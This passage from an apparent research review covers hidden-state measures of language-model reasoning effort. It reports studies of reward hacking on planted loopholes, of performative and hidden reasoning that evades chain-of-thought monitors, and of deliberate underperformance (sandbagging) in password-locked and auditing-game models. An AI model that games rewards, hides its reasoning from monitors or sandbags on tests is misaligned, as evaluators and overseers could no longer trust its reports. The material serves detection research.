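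The result depends on giving the shallow head the current token. When the head lacked that token, the divergence was also high for the languages the models had already learned. Artificial languages are far simpler than real questions, where a model may mix recall and inference within a sentence.

In MiMo-7B, which has a built-in extra head, the divergence correlated at only 0.18 with the difficulty of mathematics problems when the model read their solutions. When it wrote the solutions itself, the correlation was 0.20 after controlling for predictability. In both cases, the divergence explains no more than about 4 percent of the variation in difficulty.

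Herrmann and colleagues then paired a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem. The correct answer had the lower divergence in 67.1 percent of pairs. (One figure caption has this reversed, but the result matches the main text.) Choosing the answer the model gave the higher average probability was right in 73.3 percent of pairs. They did not report how well token count did.

### When right and wrong solutions separate

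In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun and colleagues prompted three versions of Llama-3.1-8B to label each reasoning step ("Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on) and recorded the hidden state just before each label. The hidden states for each step occupied their own region, so a linear probe could identify which step was about to begin. The probes were still 83 to 93 percent accurate when the prompt did not require labels. The regions show how far the model has got through its solution, which is different from how hard it is working.

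Correct and incorrect solutions differed more at the end than at the start. On GSM8K, the average distance between the states before steps 1 and 2 was 170.1 for correct solutions and 169.8 for incorrect ones. From the last step to the answer, the average was 115.0 for correct solutions and 101.6 for incorrect ones.

A classifier trained on the last step and the final state predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.85, averaged over three runs. The number of steps scored 0.65, and measures based on the logit lens scored 0.77. The classifier still scored 0.85 with solution lengths balanced. A classifier using only the first steps scored about 0.63.

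Sun and colleagues conclude that correctness depends partly on how the model reaches its final state, but the final state alone gave an average AUROC of 0.81 across layers, and adding the last movement raised it only to 0.83. The classifier also transferred poorly. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on harder mathematics problems, and to 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the model chose its own format.

A similar claim, about how a model's uncertainty changes as it reasons, weakened when other researchers tried to reproduce it. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that answers are more reliable when the model's uncertainty about the final answer falls at every step. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction, found that in every condition tested, the final level of uncertainty mattered more than whether it had fallen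 at every step.

Sun and colleagues also used their classifier to monitor a model as it solved GSM8K problems. The classifier flagged about 12 percent of solutions (roughly 160 of 1,319) just before the model gave its answer. Ninety of the flagged solutions, a little over half, were wrong. Prompting the model to write another step corrected 26 of those 90 but made 14 correct solutions wrong.

### Has anyone tested curvature on the same data?

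No published study appears to have compared the curvature of a token trajectory with StALT, the deep-thinking ratio or multiple token divergence on the same texts. The closest comparison comes from Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*. They averaged the hidden states in each block of 500 tokens, giving a path of $N$ points, and measured how well each step $v_n$ lined up with the overall movement $u$ from the first block to the last:

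$$\text{Aligned Change} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\frac{v_n\cdot u}{\|v_n\|\,\|u\|}.$$

If all the steps are equally long, this score equals the directness of the path, because the steps' components along $u$ add up to the straight-line distance from the path's start to its end. In three reasoning models, the score predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for a measure of the angle between hidden states at neighbouring layers and 0.44 for the entropy of the final answer.

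However, directness falls with length. If the blocks were unrelated, Aligned Change would be about 0.25 for a text of 2,500 tokens and 0.05 for one of 10,500. If shorter answers are more often correct, length alone could account for much of the 0.73 AUROC. Vilas and colleagues do not include token count in this comparison. They show that choosing the shortest of five answers to the same problem is less accurate than a majority vote, but the AUROC also reflects differences between problems, where length may predict correctness much better.

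Two other studies used curvature to predict correctness, with conflicting results. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) reports that correct reasoning moves further and bends less than incorrect reasoning. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) found no such difference in COCONUT, a method in which a model reasons by passing hidden states back to itself instead of writing words. In one of three comparisons, total curvature was 9.32 for one group and 9.38 for the other ($p = 0.161$), and the differences in the other two were also small. COCONUT is a useful case because it has no written reasoning whose wording could affect the path.

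### Access, cost and timing

All of these scores need access to the model's internals, but they differ in what they read and when they are ready.

| Score | What it needs | Extra computation | Ready at each token? | Main target | Compared with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StALT | Hidden states at all layers | Small | Yes | Correctness | Slightly ahead in Qwen3, behind in two other models |
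| Deep-thinking ratio | Hidden states at most layers | Large | Yes | Correctness | Ahead on average, but only because of one setting |
| Multiple token divergence | An extra prediction head | Small if the head exists | Yes | Type of task, difficulty, correctness | Not reported |
| Late-step classifier | Hidden states at step boundaries and labelled answers | Very small | No, only near the end | Correctness | Ahead of step count |
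| Curvature | Hidden states at one layer | Very small | Yes | Next-token entropy | Not reported |

The deep-thinking ratio takes a lot of computation because it converts the hidden state into a full set of token probabilities at many layers. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and hidden states of 3,000 numbers, each conversion takes 600 million multiplications. Thirty conversions take 18 billion, about as many as running an 18-billion-parameter model for one token. Measuring only some of the tokens would reduce the computation.

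StALT needs little arithmetic, but Furuya and Tanimura calculated it after generation, by running the finished text through the model again. Its AUROC on MATH-500 in the Qwen3 models was 0.63 to 0.69 when calculated from only the first quarter of each answer, and 0.69 to 0.78 when calculated from the whole answer.

StALT, the deep-thinking ratio and multiple token divergence are averages over tokens, so, unlike directness, they do not automatically shrink as a text gets longer. They can still change with length if longer texts contain a larger share of easy tokens.

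### Correctness is not effort

A perfect measure of effort could be useless for predicting correctness. Suppose a model recalls 50 answers and works out another 50, and half of each group is correct. A score that perfectly separated recall from reasoning would have an AUROC of 0.5 for correctness. Conversely, a score could predict correctness well just by detecting easy questions.

A result from Masoomi and colleagues is an example of the second problem. The geometry of the path over the first 64 tokens of each answer predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 in three models. Using a fixed number of tokens removes differences in length, but the questions varied in difficulty, and the models answered most of them either always correctly or always incorrectly. A predictor could therefore score well just by recognising the hard questions.

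The scores also give conflicting results on whether correct answers take more effort. Correct answers tend to have higher StALT and a higher deep-thinking ratio, but lower multiple token divergence. An earlier measure by Herrmann and colleagues was instead higher for correct answers in a small Llama model. They suggest that some models tend to overcomplicate their reasoning and others to oversimplify it. If so, an operator could not tell from correctness alone whether a higher or lower score means more effort.

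A few studies use targets closer to effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier finding by de Varda and colleagues that the number of tokens in a reasoning model's chain of thought tracked how long people took on seven kinds of reasoning task. This held in DeepSeek-R1 and five other open models. Critics question whether chain-of-thought length measures effort at all, but the result makes token count a strong competing measure here too.

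*Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) compares useful reasoning with redundant text in solutions that reach the right answer, so correctness cannot explain any difference between the two. Hidden states moved further from sentence to sentence in the useful parts, even after controlling for sentence length, but the distances for useful and redundant text overlapped substantially.

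MiMo-7B would be a good model for a direct comparison, because its weights are public and its built-in head lets researchers calculate all four token-by-token scores. They could vary how much the model has to work out while keeping the problems similar, then test whether curvature adds information beyond the other scores and token count. The public archive from Gjølbye and colleagues stores only every tenth token at five layers, but StALT needs neighbouring tokens and the deep-thinking ratio needs nearly every layer. The archive does contain the generated texts, so researchers could run them through the same models again and calculate curvature, StALT and the deep-thinking ratio for each one.

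## Shortcuts and reasoning that is not written down

A chain of thought can misrepresent a model's computation by showing work that the answer never depended on, or by leaving out work that it did depend on. A monitor that reads only the text will overestimate effort in the first case and underestimate it in the second, so a score based on hidden states would be most useful in these cases. The main methods for studying these mismatches do not use curvature, but they provide evidence about what the model was doing in an individual run, which most experiments on curvature lack.

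### How early the answer earns the reward

Reward hacking is a form of shortcutting in which a model exploits a flaw in how its answers are scored. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), Wang, Joshi and colleagues focus on hacks that leave the chain of thought looking normal. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), relies on the idea that a model with a shortcut can give a rewarded answer long before its written reasoning would support one.

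TRACE cuts a finished chain of thought at several points, and at each cut it inserts the marker that ends the reasoning and forces the model to answer. In mathematics, it samples five answers per cut and records the share that earn the reward. In programming, it takes one program per cut and records the share of tests that program passes. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the percentage of the chain of thought kept. These two curves are invented.

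| Share of the text kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Model copies a leaked answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The alarm threshold is the model's average score before it was trained on the task. If that average were 0.35, TRACE would flag the second response but not the first.

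To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on tasks with planted loopholes. In the mathematics tasks, either the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, or the scoring program accepted any negative number. In the programming tasks, either the prompt contained the solution, or any program containing "else" passed.

They labelled each response by testing whether it depended on the loophole. For leaked answers, they put a wrong answer in the prompt and checked whether the model then failed. For flawed scoring, they scored the response again without the flaw.

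Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with larger language models that read the chain of thought and looked for signs of cheating. They report gains of over 65 percent in mathematics and over 30 percent in programming. Their measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct, $P$, with the share of hacks caught, $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

One test used responses from a single 3-billion-parameter model that had access to leaked answers for only some problems. In mathematics, TRACE's F1 score was close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the text monitors. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the text monitors scored below 0.1.

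These scores depend on how common hacks are. If half the responses are hacks, flagging every response gives an F1 score of 0.67, so TRACE's 0.6 in programming could be worse than flagging everything. If only a fifth are hacks, flagging everything gives 0.33, and 0.6 is an improvement. The result in mathematics is convincing unless nearly all the responses were hacks.

Text monitors did better when the model had to do some work to use the shortcut. If the prompt gave the answer as a multi-step calculation, the model tended to write down the steps, and the larger monitor detected them.

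### A shortcut can still involve a lot of computation

TRACE gives a higher score when the model needed less of its written reasoning, so padding raises the score. A model that needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning to find an answer and stops there scores close to 0. If it continues with 3,000 tokens of unnecessary checks, the answer is available after a quarter of the text and the score rises to 0.75. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adjusting the threshold using problems without loopholes. Scores are also high for questions the model can answer or guess without written reasoning, such as multiple-choice questions.

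Even a perfect measure of reasoning effort could miss the loophole for negative numbers, whether it used curvature, StALT or the deep-thinking ratio, because a model that exploits the loophole may do as much arithmetic as one that doesn't. In one example, the model works through a problem about arranging books and then puts a minus sign in front of its result. TRACE detects this hack because the model also gives negative answers when forced to stop early.

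Curvature is more promising for leaked answers, and it would be easier to use at runtime than TRACE, which needs the finished text because it cuts at percentages of the total length. With ten cuts and five samples per cut, TRACE also needs 50 forced answers for each response.

Leaked answers also let researchers compare runs with identical reasoning text. They could take a chain of thought that a model wrote with the correct answer, say 12, in the prompt, and run it through the model again with the 12 in the prompt replaced by another number. The model would have the correct answer in advance only in the first run. Because the reasoning text would be the same in both runs, its wording and length could not explain a difference in curvature. Predictability still could, since a text that leads to 12 is easier to predict when the prompt contains 12, so the researchers would also need to compare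 next-token entropy.

### Answers that settle before the reasoning starts

Models also write unnecessary reasoning when nobody has planted a loophole. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux contains exam questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond contains science questions that often require several steps.

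The researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways at many points in each chain of thought. They applied a probe to the hidden states, forced the model to answer immediately, and asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far indicated an answer.

Ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, probably because information about the answer appears at different places in different texts. The researchers instead used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far and classify the weighted average. A simple linear probe may therefore be a weaker baseline for judging curvature in long reasoning than on short prompts.

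On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers summarised this by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the text.

| Gap between rates of improvement | Probe and text monitor | Forced answer and text monitor |
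|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For example, the gap would be 0.5 if a probe's accuracy rose steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the text while the monitor's rose from 0.30 to 0.90. The gap can be near zero even when the probe detects more than the text reveals, because the probe's accuracy may stay above the monitor's by a constant amount. The values for GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond are still about half those on MMLU-Redux, so performative reasoning is not limited to easy questions.

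In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about what the term "New World Order" means. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in option B was over 90 percent from the start. In another example, about Python code, the probe's top answer was at first the one that is correct in Python 2. This changed when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

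When an answer settles early, the model may have recalled it, or it might have worked it out while processing the question. Boppana and colleagues infer recall from the type of question, so confirming it would still require testing the model on changed versions of the questions.

The probe can also be used to decide when to stop a model's reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95 percent confident saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 percent saved half the tokens and also kept 97 percent of the accuracy. The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80 percent on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, for "similar accuracy". If half the text on GPQA-Diamond is nearly unnecessary, even responses with apparently genuine reasoning contain a lot of padding.

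Expressions of doubt are a rough guide to whether the model is undecided. In DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU-Redux, steps that backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation made up 2.0 percent of the steps when the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 percent otherwise. The difference is clear, but it does not support the abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" when the model's confidence shifts. The timing of these steps also did not consistently match changes in the probe's confidence.

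Training can also make these expressions misleading. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda rewarded Qwen3-235B for correct answers and for reasoning that misled another model. Qwen3-235B learned to write the correct answer, add a word such as "wait" or "however", continue with faulty reasoning, and then give the original answer. A monitor that treated a sharp turn in the representations at "wait" as a sign that the model was reconsidering its answer would also be wrong.

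### Decisions about tools

The same pattern appears when a model decides whether to use a tool, such as a search function. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this decision in two small reasoning models on two benchmarks. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.90 before the models wrote any reasoning, in all four combinations of model and benchmark. Part of this result may come from easy cases, since prompts in one benchmark can list no tools.

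The researchers also pushed the hidden states along the direction that separated the two decisions. At the strongest settings, with thinking switched on, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction of the push. Pushing along an unrelated direction reversed none, so the early signal affects what the model does.

In most cases, the push also made the chain of thought longer, although the task had not changed, and the extra text often justified the new decision. In one example, the model had no tool for playing a song, so it set the volume to 100 instead. Length would be a misleading measure of effort here, and these pairs of runs could be used to test whether curvature is a better one.

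Boppana and colleagues' probes estimate when the answer settles in each run, which is an even better target for curvature to predict. Researchers could test whether curvature over the first 500 tokens predicts that moment better than next-token entropy alone. Comparing curvature before and after the answer settles would be less reliable, because a model that goes back over the same options repeats itself, which may straighten the path. Where the possible answers are known in advance, a probe would still be more useful, because it also identifies the answer. Curvature could add more in open-ended tasks with no fixed list of answers.

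### Hard problems without written working

Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, says some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

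One of AISI's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. Difficulty is estimated as the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models reached only about 6 minutes.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) finds that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and equals $2^s$ when surprisal averages $s$ bits per token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link. Some changes in architecture also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. draganover notes reports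 that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times and so can take more steps in sequence before it writes each token.

Models' growing capacity for unwritten reasoning could make curvature scores misleading. In the GPT-2 and Pythia families, larger models and models with more training generally had straighter token trajectories. If the same holds for the newest models, curvature will fall from one generation to the next even as that capacity grows. An operator who kept an old curvature threshold might conclude that new models are reasoning less hard.

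### Better answers after a row of dots

The clearest experiments on unwritten reasoning use filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. Researchers place the filler between the question and the answer and tell the model not to reason in words. The filler is the same for every question, so a reader can't learn anything from it about how the model reached its answer.

Filler tokens such as dots can still help because the model computes a hidden state for each one at every layer, and later tokens can use the results. This lets the model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps, because a result from layer 20 of one dot is available to the next dot only from layer 21 onwards. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it processes that result again from the first layer, so it can take more steps in sequence.

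Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) recount in *Reading Between the Dots* that early studies found no benefit from filler in commercial models in 2023, and that small models could later learn to use it, but only with special training. More recent models benefit without such training. The table gives the accuracies that Brauer and colleagues measured without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
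|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Add two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Find one variable, then use it to find the next | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help. When Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, wrote the filler itself, its accuracy on the equations also rose, from 29 percent to 39 percent with 25 dots and to 46 percent with 25 counting tokens.

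Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,000 problems per task and found that the benefit of filler varied greatly. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models received the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11.2 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.7 | +1.0 |
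| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +8.7 | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.8 | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.6 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.3 | −0.4 |

The largest gain was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, but it is probably unreliable. Anthropic's API did not let the researchers insert filler into that model's replies, and they warn that this may have affected which answers they could count. Judging by the margins of error, most models' scores are based on about 1,000 answers, but the Opus 4.6 score with filler is based on only about 80.

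The kind of filler also mattered. Counting did not help Qwen3-235B with multiplication, but some other sequences did. In a related model, Qwen3.5-397B, lists of words such as animal names reduced multiplication accuracy almost to zero because the model wrote long texts instead of short answers.

A gain in accuracy from filler tokens does not prove that the model is working on the question while it processes them. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from using any information from the question, the filler still improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication problems given without worked examples. That improvement must have another cause, such as a change in where the model directs its attention.

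The researchers also tested whether filler helps a model pursue a second goal. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5 percent of the odd products without filler and 44.5 percent with filler. Filler did not make its multiplication less accurate when it gave an answer. This rule is fairly easy to apply because a product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd, so the model only has to check their last digits. Filler gave no significant gain on two harder rules.

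### Reading the intermediate values

Brauer and colleagues also recovered what the models were computing during the filler. They applied the logit lens to every filler token's hidden states in the second half of the network. They subtracted each vocabulary token's average probability across questions from its probability on the given question, which removes tokens that appear whatever the question is. They then summed the differences over all these positions and layers and kept the 50 tokens with the highest totals.

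In the example with tungsten and carbon, the intermediate values are 74 and 6. For questions that the models answered correctly, the intermediate values were among the top two candidates in 35 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the task and model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 guessed the intermediate values from the list of 50 tokens, the figure rose to between 82 and 94 percent. With shuffled lists, it was about 1 percent.

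Some of Sonnet's success came from inference. When the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random ones, Sonnet's accuracy was still 39 percent, down from 82 percent. Sonnet may have inferred some numbers from related words in the list, such as the names of elements. Sonnet added almost nothing on the equations, which contain only random numbers and meaningless variable names, but DeepSeek V3's intermediate value was in the top two 82 percent of the time without Sonnet's help.

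To test whether the models use these values, the researchers transplanted stored information from the filler of one question into the filler of another. In one experiment, both questions added the same number to different facts. When the filler was 100 dots, the transplant raised the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second question. In 13 percent of cases, the model answered the second question with the first question's answer.

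The effect also depended on which filler positions were transplanted. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first fact was clearest early in the filler and the second appeared later. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first fact was readable produced 93 percent of the full effect, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect.

### Curvature where the text never changes

Filler would be an excellent test of curvature because the measured text has the same wording and length for every question. Each dot should also be easy to predict after a few examples, so surprisal would hardly vary. Neither Brauer and colleagues nor Baherwani and colleagues report curvature in their main results.

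The questions before the filler would still need careful matching. One version could be "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21. What is 3da − 79?" The model has to find that da is 81 before it can reach the answer, 164. The other version could ask for 3ab − 79, which is 74 and takes one fewer step. The two prompts differ only in one variable name. If curvature over the following dots differed consistently between the two versions across many such pairs, the filler's wording and length could not explain the difference.

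In models such as DeepSeek V3, which do not add position information to the input vectors, identical dots have identical vectors before the first layer. The steps between them have length zero, so the turning angle is undefined, as it is for repeated frames in a video. Straightening relative to the input would therefore be undefined too. Counting tokens would avoid this problem. Steps between dots may also be small in later layers, and rounding in compressed models could then make the path look jagged. Brauer and colleagues used compressed models for most of their work on hidden states.

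Even a clear difference in curvature would be weaker evidence than the decoded values. A higher angle could mean the model is doing an extra step of arithmetic, but it could also reflect uncertainty or some other response to the question. Finding 81 in the hidden states when it appears nowhere in the prompt has few explanations other than computation. A decoded value can also be tested with a transplant, because it implies which answer the model should move towards.

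Decoding can also show where the reasoning failed. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer for the sum of two numbers it had to recall, both numbers could still be decoded but their sum could not, so the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them. Curvature could not show this because it does not indicate which numbers the hidden states represent.

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names, and the models were not trying to hide anything. The logit lens might miss a plan, an intention or a computation that does not correspond to any word. Access to hidden states seems to matter in other settings too. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared monitors for models that reason in words and for models that reason in hidden states. How well the monitors detected reliance on a hint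 depended more on the task and on their access to the model's internals than on how the model reasoned.

Calculating curvature doesn't require converting hidden states into token probabilities, so curvature might respond to computation that the logit lens cannot read. It also takes much less compute than decoding or the deep-thinking ratio, which both require that conversion at many layers. A monitor could calculate curvature at every token and decode only where it was unusual, but experiments with filler would first have to show that curvature changes when the model is computing something.

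## Deliberate underperformance on tests

Developers and governments decide how to release a model partly by testing it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A model that sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability, could pass such a test despite having the dangerous ability. A low effort score could help detect sandbagging if the model does less work when it isn't trying, but some ways of failing on purpose may take more work than an honest answer.

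### Models built to fail

Researchers have few natural cases of sandbagging to study. UK AISI searched the records of its past tests, which covered many models and tasks, and found no evidence of it. It found some signs that models recognised they were being tested, and some "soft refusals". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review, points out that the prompts in one well-known sandbagging study told the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions.

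Most researchers therefore induce sandbagging themselves. The easiest way is to tell a model to underperform. Another is to train it to answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. Researchers can then use the password to check that the model still has the ability, so they know which answers it has sandbagged. *Password-locked models*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that these models may resemble deceptive ones both in how they behave and in how they suppress an ability. *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* gives reasons to doubt this, including that natural sandbagging may not work like a simple conditional rule.

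### The auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reports a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team built five models and chose the tests. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes. They then had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models. Throughout, they could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model they knew was honest. The table shows their estimate, after each stage, of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

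| Model | What it was | First stage | Second stage, with retraining allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated the weaker model on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger that underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest model that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest model that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | The weaker model itself, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

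The auditors classified one model correctly in the first stage and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes resembled the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. Asked to count musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs, Cedar listed the chairs as an item, noted that they were not an instrument, and answered 8. With the password, it gave the correct answer, 11. The auditors had expected all five models to be more capable than their own comparison model, so Yew's transcripts looked suspicious to them even though Yew behaved the same way as that model.

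Changing the prompt did not help either. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised scores.

The probes did better. The auditors trained them to distinguish a model's hidden states when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one. On many tests, the probe scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for the weaker model. Analysis after the game showed that they were also higher for Cedar without its password than with it, even after controlling for whether the answers were correct. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. The probes gave false alarms on double negatives in Baobab and could not detect Oak's sandbagging at all. In separate experiments, UK AISI found that probes did worse on models trained to sandbag than on models told to sandbag.

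Retraining was the most effective method. The auditors retrained four of the five models, each time on a single correct solution from a stronger model. This brought Cedar up to its full ability. The auditors ran out of time to retrain Yew, or to train Oak on a hacking challenge. When the researchers trained Oak on one after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, although its password raised the score by only 13. So the gain from retraining does not measure how much a model was holding back. Retraining can also improve an honest model, such as Baobab, which gained 10 points on difficult science questions. That gain kept the auditors suspicious of it.

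Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They had only ten models, including five from a practice game, so they could not estimate error rates.

### Adding noise and comparing activations

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding random noise to a model's weights could also recover hidden abilities. Noise usually worsens an honest model's performance, but it can improve a sandbagging model's performance if it disrupts the underperformance before it damages the ability.

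Taylor and colleagues tried this on Cedar and Oak after the game. They divided each model's best accuracy across noise levels by its accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 where they didn't, a gap too small to detect sandbagging reliably. In models told to sandbag, the ratio had typically been about 2.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results from noise. When models were told to fail exam questions, noise raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27 to 56 percent but slightly lowered GPT-OSS-20B's. Two password-locked models still scored only about 16 percent with noise, but five worked examples in the prompt raised their scores to between 51 and 58 percent.

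*Think Before You Lie* (2026) suggests that noise sometimes works because deceptive states are unstable, so repeated disturbances tend to push a model out of them. In the paper's experiments, applying noise only once had mostly neutral effects.

Another approach compares a suspect model with a clean one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to trigger a hidden behaviour, so the clean model does not learn it. The two models' hidden states should therefore differ most on prompts that do trigger it.

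The one sandbagger tested was a version of Gemma 2 that scored near chance on multiple-choice questions unless given its password. Among 518 groups of prompts, the multiple-choice group was an outlier, 11 to 13 standard deviations above the benign average. This shows that the model processes such questions unusually, but not that it is underperforming. A model trained to answer multiple-choice questions better might stand out too.

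### Where a model suppresses its ability

Tan, Le and Williams-King looked for the point in the network where sandbagging takes effect. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), they made three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters sandbag on easy science questions. At each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state in the sandbagging condition from the average in the honest one and scaled the difference to length 1. This gave a direction $v$. They then let the model sandbag but changed its hidden state $h$ at one layer to

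$$h' = h + (t - h\cdot v)\,v,$$

where $t$ is the average honest value along $v$. The edit replaces one coordinate and leaves everything at right angles to it alone.

Recovery is the share of the gap between sandbagging and honest accuracy that the edit closes. If a model scores 90 percent honestly, 10 percent while sandbagging and 87 percent after the edit, the recovery is 77/80, or 96 percent. The median recovery was also 96 percent across 33 models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In 28 of the 33, an edit at one layer recovered at least 70 percent of the gap.

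Whether the edits worked depended on the layer. In one version of Llama-3-8B, they worked from layer 11 to layer 19. The model's answer became fixed near layer 22, and Tan and colleagues argue that edits after that point come too late. The method failed in all 15 models with a lock that rewrites the whole hidden state across many layers. In those models, and in the ones with fine-tuned password locks, inserting the stored attention data from a prompt with the password restored full accuracy. With the correct password, this was guaranteed because inserting the data is mathematically equivalent to supplying the password. More surprisingly, data from a wrong password in the same format worked equally well.

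Niyigaba and colleagues compared how attention heads vary together across 400 questions. When four models followed instructions to deliberately underperform, heads had fewer strong connections within their own groups, and this held for all four methods of defining the groups. The decreases were small, from 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, but rewording the honest prompt never changed connectivity by more than 0.24 points. Weaker coordination does not necessarily mean less computation, and the statistic needs hundreds of answers, so it cannot be used to score a single answer.

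### Three ways to fail on purpose

If a model doesn't try to solve a question, its effort should look low. If it solves the question and then gives a wrong answer, its effort should look about normal. If it deliberates about how to fail, its effort may look higher than an honest model's.

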